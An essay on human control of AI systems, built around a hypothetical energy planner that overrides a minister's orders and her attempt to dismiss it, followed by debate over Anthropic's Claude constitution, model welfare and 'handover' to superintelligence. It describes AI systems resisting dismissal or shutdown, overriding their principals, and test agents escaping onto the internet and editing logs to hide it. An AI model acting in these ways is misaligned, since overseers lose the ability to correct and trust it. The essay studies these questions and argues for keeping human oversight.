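Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them, which includes being able to replace a goal. If the minister changes her mind in January and the change would survive reflection, the planner will act on it, perhaps before she has thought of it herself. She gets her new goal, so she seems to have kept this part of control.

However, what people think on reflection depends partly on their experience, and the planner now decides much of what they experience. Most people in Stockholm opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one in 2006. After a seven-month trial, a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it. Suppose the planner can either keep the country's gas boilers or replace them with district heating, and after ten years with either, the minister would approve of the one she had. Predicting her views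 faithfully then doesn't tell the planner which to choose, so the planner decides unless people reserve such choices for themselves.

She may also want to be free to make mistakes. Suppose she gives 100 orders over the winter and would take back eight of them on reflection. A planner that acts on her considered judgement does what the other 92 require, but so would one that never read her orders and predicted her judgement equally well. Her orders may therefore have no effect, even though the planner complies with 92% of them. It refuses all eight of the unwise orders, which are the only ones that could show whether she commands it.

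People may not lose much if a faithful substitute can overrule them. In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted refused women the vote in federal elections, and in 1971 about two thirds approved it. A system acting on the considered judgement of the 1959 voters might have given women the vote twelve years earlier. The men had the right to make that mistake, but women bore the consequences. Still, the Swiss corrected it themselves, by arguing and voting again. A system that could overrule a referendum for a good reason could also do so for a bad reason.

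The minister's right to end the arrangement is harder to give up. If she orders the planner to return control of the heating to the ministry, it complies only if it predicts that she would endorse the order on reflection. Otherwise, it treats the order as another mistake. She loses little by this while its predictions are correct, but she wants the right in case they stop being correct, and the planner would then be using faulty predictions to decide whether to accept its dismissal. She needs to be able to end the arrangement with an order that the planner follows even if it predicts she wouldn't endorse it.

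The minister also needs people who can take over from the AI planner. Suppose the ministry has 200 energy planners, loses 8% of them a year and stops hiring. It has 87 left after ten years and 38 after twenty. The law may still let her dismiss the AI planner, but nobody can then manage the winter energy supply. The ministry could keep its skills by having staff plan one region by hand every year, though that region's plan would be somewhat worse.

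Finally, the minister needs to know that the arrangement is working. Suppose two planners behave identically for eleven winters, after which only one remains faithful. She couldn't tell from those winters which one she has. Control requires good results and the ability to notice and respond when something goes wrong, so she would have to keep checking some outcomes through meters and hospital accounts, and keep thinking some decisions through for herself.

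### A servant, a trustee or a ruler

A servant follows orders. A trustee uses its own judgement on behalf of other people, but is bound by set terms and has to account to those people. A ruler may also use its judgement for other people's good, but those people can't remove it.

| | Servant | Trustee | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes everyday decisions | The person served | The trustee, within its terms | The ruler |
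| What happens to an unwise order | The servant carries it out | The trustee may refuse, and must explain why | The ruler does as it thinks best |
| Who can end the arrangement | The person served | The beneficiaries or a court | Nobody, unless the ruler agrees |

All three might run the same winter identically. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their member of parliament owed them his judgement and should not sacrifice it to their opinion. He followed his own judgement on Irish trade and relief for Catholics, which many of them disliked, and he withdrew from the 1780 election because he was going to lose. Burke was a trustee, but if the voters had been unable to remove him, he would have been their ruler, even with the same opinions.

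English trust law has a similar safeguard. Since an 1841 case, adult beneficiaries who together own everything in a trust have been able to end it, even if the trustee thinks this is foolish.

By this test, a planner that accepts dismissal only when it predicts that the minister would approve on reflection is a ruler, however kind and accurate. It is a trustee if it accepts dismissal whenever she actually orders it, and if she can check enough of its work to know when she should. She then keeps control of the main goals, though not of the thousands of steps towards them. But trust law works because judges can understand a trustee's accounts, and there might be no court that could understand the accounts of a very capable planner.

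### The character Anthropic describes to Claude

Developers have to decide which of these roles to train a system for. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour it wants the model to have and is also used in training. The role it describes is mostly that of a trustee, but one who accepts dismissal as a servant would.

Anthropic considers two simpler designs and rejects both. One is a system with no values of its own, which would refuse to help build a bioweapon only because its developer forbade it. If such a system stopped obeying, it would have no other reason to behave well. Anthropic also worries that training for obedience and indifference could spread into other traits, and that a mind without values would be less human-like and so less familiar. The other is a system that simply does what it thinks is right. It might be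 mistaken, and it could then impose its mistake on everyone.

Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and to place a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. Claude may express disagreement and act as a "conscientious objector" by refusing to take part, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, escape, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic wants this priority to hold even when it seems to conflict with Claude's other values.

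One reason for Claude not to resist human control is that, even if it were right that resisting would do good and had strong evidence for this, people wouldn't have that evidence. Anthropic wants people to be able to reasonably trust Claude on the evidence they do have, and accepts that Claude will then sometimes give way when resisting would have been better. Anthropic expects to allow its models more independence as trust grows, but treats giving AI irrevocable power over important matters as a much larger step that calls for extreme caution.

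Anthropic describes the two parts of this character, good values and a priority on oversight, as insurance for each other. If training fails to instil good values, the priority on oversight should let people correct the model, and if that priority fails, good values should limit the damage. This helps less if both tend to fail together, which seems likely because the same company instils both by similar methods. Describing a character to a model also doesn't guarantee that the model will have it, as Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real organisations showed.

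### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, who wants superintelligence to remain subordinate, thinks part of this training is a serious mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he objects to Anthropic telling Claude that its moral status is "deeply uncertain" and that its interests may matter. He argues that a system trained this way will act as if it is entitled to freedom and protection. He says controlling something more capable than humanity is already an immense challenge, and controlling something that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

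He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular. The company trains Claude on a text that expresses uncertainty about Claude's inner life, Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people take this as a hint that Claude has one. He is right that such statements are poor evidence. By the same reasoning, if a model had learned to deny having feelings, its denials would be no evidence that it lacks them.

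Suleyman's main example is the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing simply aimed to score well on a benchmark. They passed more than 70,000 messages through a message board they had built, broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. Suleyman asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they were unjustly imprisoned.

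But in his account, wanting a high score was enough to make these agents escape, even without a belief that they had rights. A developer that removed every mention of moral status from its training would still face this problem. Even so, his claim could be true, because a grievance might give a system a reason to resist in situations where a benchmark does not.

Defenders of the constitution can reply that Anthropic tells Claude that its status is uncertain, not that it has rights, and asks it to accept shutdown either way. Anthropic also interviewed Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026, about its preferences, and gave it a blog because it had said it would like to keep publishing its reflections. Asking about a model's preferences does not give it a veto over its retirement.

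A system that only follows instructions is also dangerous, because it is ideal for anyone planning a coup. Suleyman could answer that developers can train a model to refuse certain orders without discussing its welfare. This is a good answer, and it shows that he and Anthropic disagree about two separate things: whether a model should have its own values, and whether its training should mention that it may have interests.

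Yildirim (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI Chief Says the Way Anthropic Trains Claude Could Upend Society* that Suleyman doesn't necessarily mind Anthropic publishing its speculation, as long as it stays out of the training. Keeping it out may be difficult because language models learn from so much public writing, which includes arguments about AI rights and will probably include his essay. Developers could test how much deliberately including the speculation matters by training two copies of a model, one with the passages about moral status and one without, and comparing how often each resists correction.

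### Control is a separate question from consciousness

Suleyman's essay opens by claiming that AI systems are not conscious, but his warning about control doesn't depend on that claim. A system with no feelings can resist shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, while a conscious system might accept shutdown willingly. If training a model to think it has interests makes it harder to control, it does so whether or not the model actually has them. Consciousness matters more to whether people are entitled to the control they want.

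In 2022, the philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned the usual assumption among writers on AI that more control is better. Self-control is a virtue, but complete control over another person is wrong. He argued that wanting complete control of a robot becomes more troubling the more it resembles a human being, at least because of what such control represents. Controlling an AI system might be good in itself if people could regard it as a form of self-control.

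The minister's planner could fit the second description. A gambler who asks a casino to bar her is using other people to enforce her own considered judgement, and a planner that refuses the minister's eight unwise orders does something similar. But the gambler chose the ban herself, usually for a fixed period. A state is also made up of many people, so an order that one voter considers a mistake is often what another voter wanted.

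Martin Vacek replied to Nyholm in 2023 that people should aim for considerable control instead of complete control. He also denied that controlling another person is wrong by default. Considerable control can be acceptable, and even preferable, when one person is responsible for what another does or when one acts on another's behalf. Employers, for example, are responsible for some of what their staff do and can reasonably give them instructions. On this view, an official who will take the blame for the planner's contracts has a good claim to control it, even if it turns out to have interests. But like an employer's claim, the official's would not justify every kind of control.

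Pope Leo XIV also connected control with responsibility when he spoke to AI scientists on October 30, 2026. According to Catholic World News, he argued that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

If the ministry's planner were a legal person and its contracts left a hospital without heat, the minister could blame the planner, and so could its developer. People already use companies, which are legal persons, to limit their personal liability. The concern about avoiding responsibility is a weaker argument against protections that don't involve personhood. Many countries forbid cruelty to animals but hold the owner, rather than the dog, liable when a dog bites someone. A government could similarly restrict how people treat AI systems and still hold people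 responsible for everything those systems do.

### The quarrel over handover

An AI trustee that nobody can dismiss is a ruler, and some people think humanity should eventually accept one. This would be a handover, a deliberate transfer of final authority from people to AI systems. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting people in San Francisco who regard a handover as one of the better outcomes available. One of them, who builds AI at a large company, told her that he didn't prefer it but could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

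Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander for the most ambitious version. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He has a real argument, because if the system truly knew better and truly cared, every human veto would make things worse. Teslo asks how anyone could determine that the AI was aligned, and what role the consent of most of humanity would play.

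The argument depends almost entirely on Alexander's condition. People would judge the system once, and then give up the power to act on any later judgement. Suppose their test was right 99% of the time. When it was wrong, they might have some very bad years if they could still dismiss the system, and might lose everything that came afterwards if they could not.

The idea became a public dispute on November 25, 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that people at Anthropic commonly think superintelligent systems should take over some of the decisions that humans now make. The report relied on people familiar with internal discussions and on past remarks by Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want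 to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which comes close to defending the minister's right to be wrong.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI must remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, writes that Amodei thought the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from start to finish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and more so from what other Anthropic leaders have said.

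Amodei's distinction is hard to apply. The minister gave the planner the task of keeping the country warm at the lowest cost, and never asked it to govern anyone. But carrying out that task from beginning to end means deciding which factories close and which hospitals borrow. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could then lose authority without anyone deciding to hand it over.

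Almost every prominent person in the dispute rejects handover. OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "terrible idea", Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, said people should not accept it, and Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic has disavowed it too. Mowshowitz complains that they have nothing stable to put in its place. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or would soon collapse.

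Amodei's alternative is democratic oversight and slower progress. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes him as favouring joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would take years. But he has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Lovely adds that a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build such systems at all. Amodei's case for building them depends on his belief that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

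Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in charge by using AI monitoring and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed people, but has not decided who would enforce them.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues against the belief that handover is inevitable. He named that belief in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay he marks as his own view. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on the lecture behind the essay. Ball argued that people who held this belief five or ten years ago would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than they have. This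 is fair evidence against their timing, but it doesn't settle who holds authority, since the minister could keep her job and salary while the planner decided everything. Ball conceded that the field lacks a positive vision of future institutions, and that he could be wrong if companies run by AI begin to defeat those run by people.

That possibility is why Mowshowitz expects the alternatives to fail. If a company that keeps people in charge loses customers to one that doesn't, rejecting handover in principle won't keep it in business. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, answers that more intelligent AI doesn't oblige anyone to accept AI dictators, "benevolent or otherwise", because legislators and institutions can choose how to trade efficiency against autonomy. They already do this when they require two pilots in an airliner. But a country that chose autonomy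 alone would give up efficiency that other countries kept.

Not building superintelligence has the same weakness, because it works only if every capable developer holds back and others can verify this. Its advantage over the rival plans is that nobody would have to control a superintelligent system while the agreement lasted. OpenAI's limits would also have that advantage if someone enforced them and set the first one low enough.
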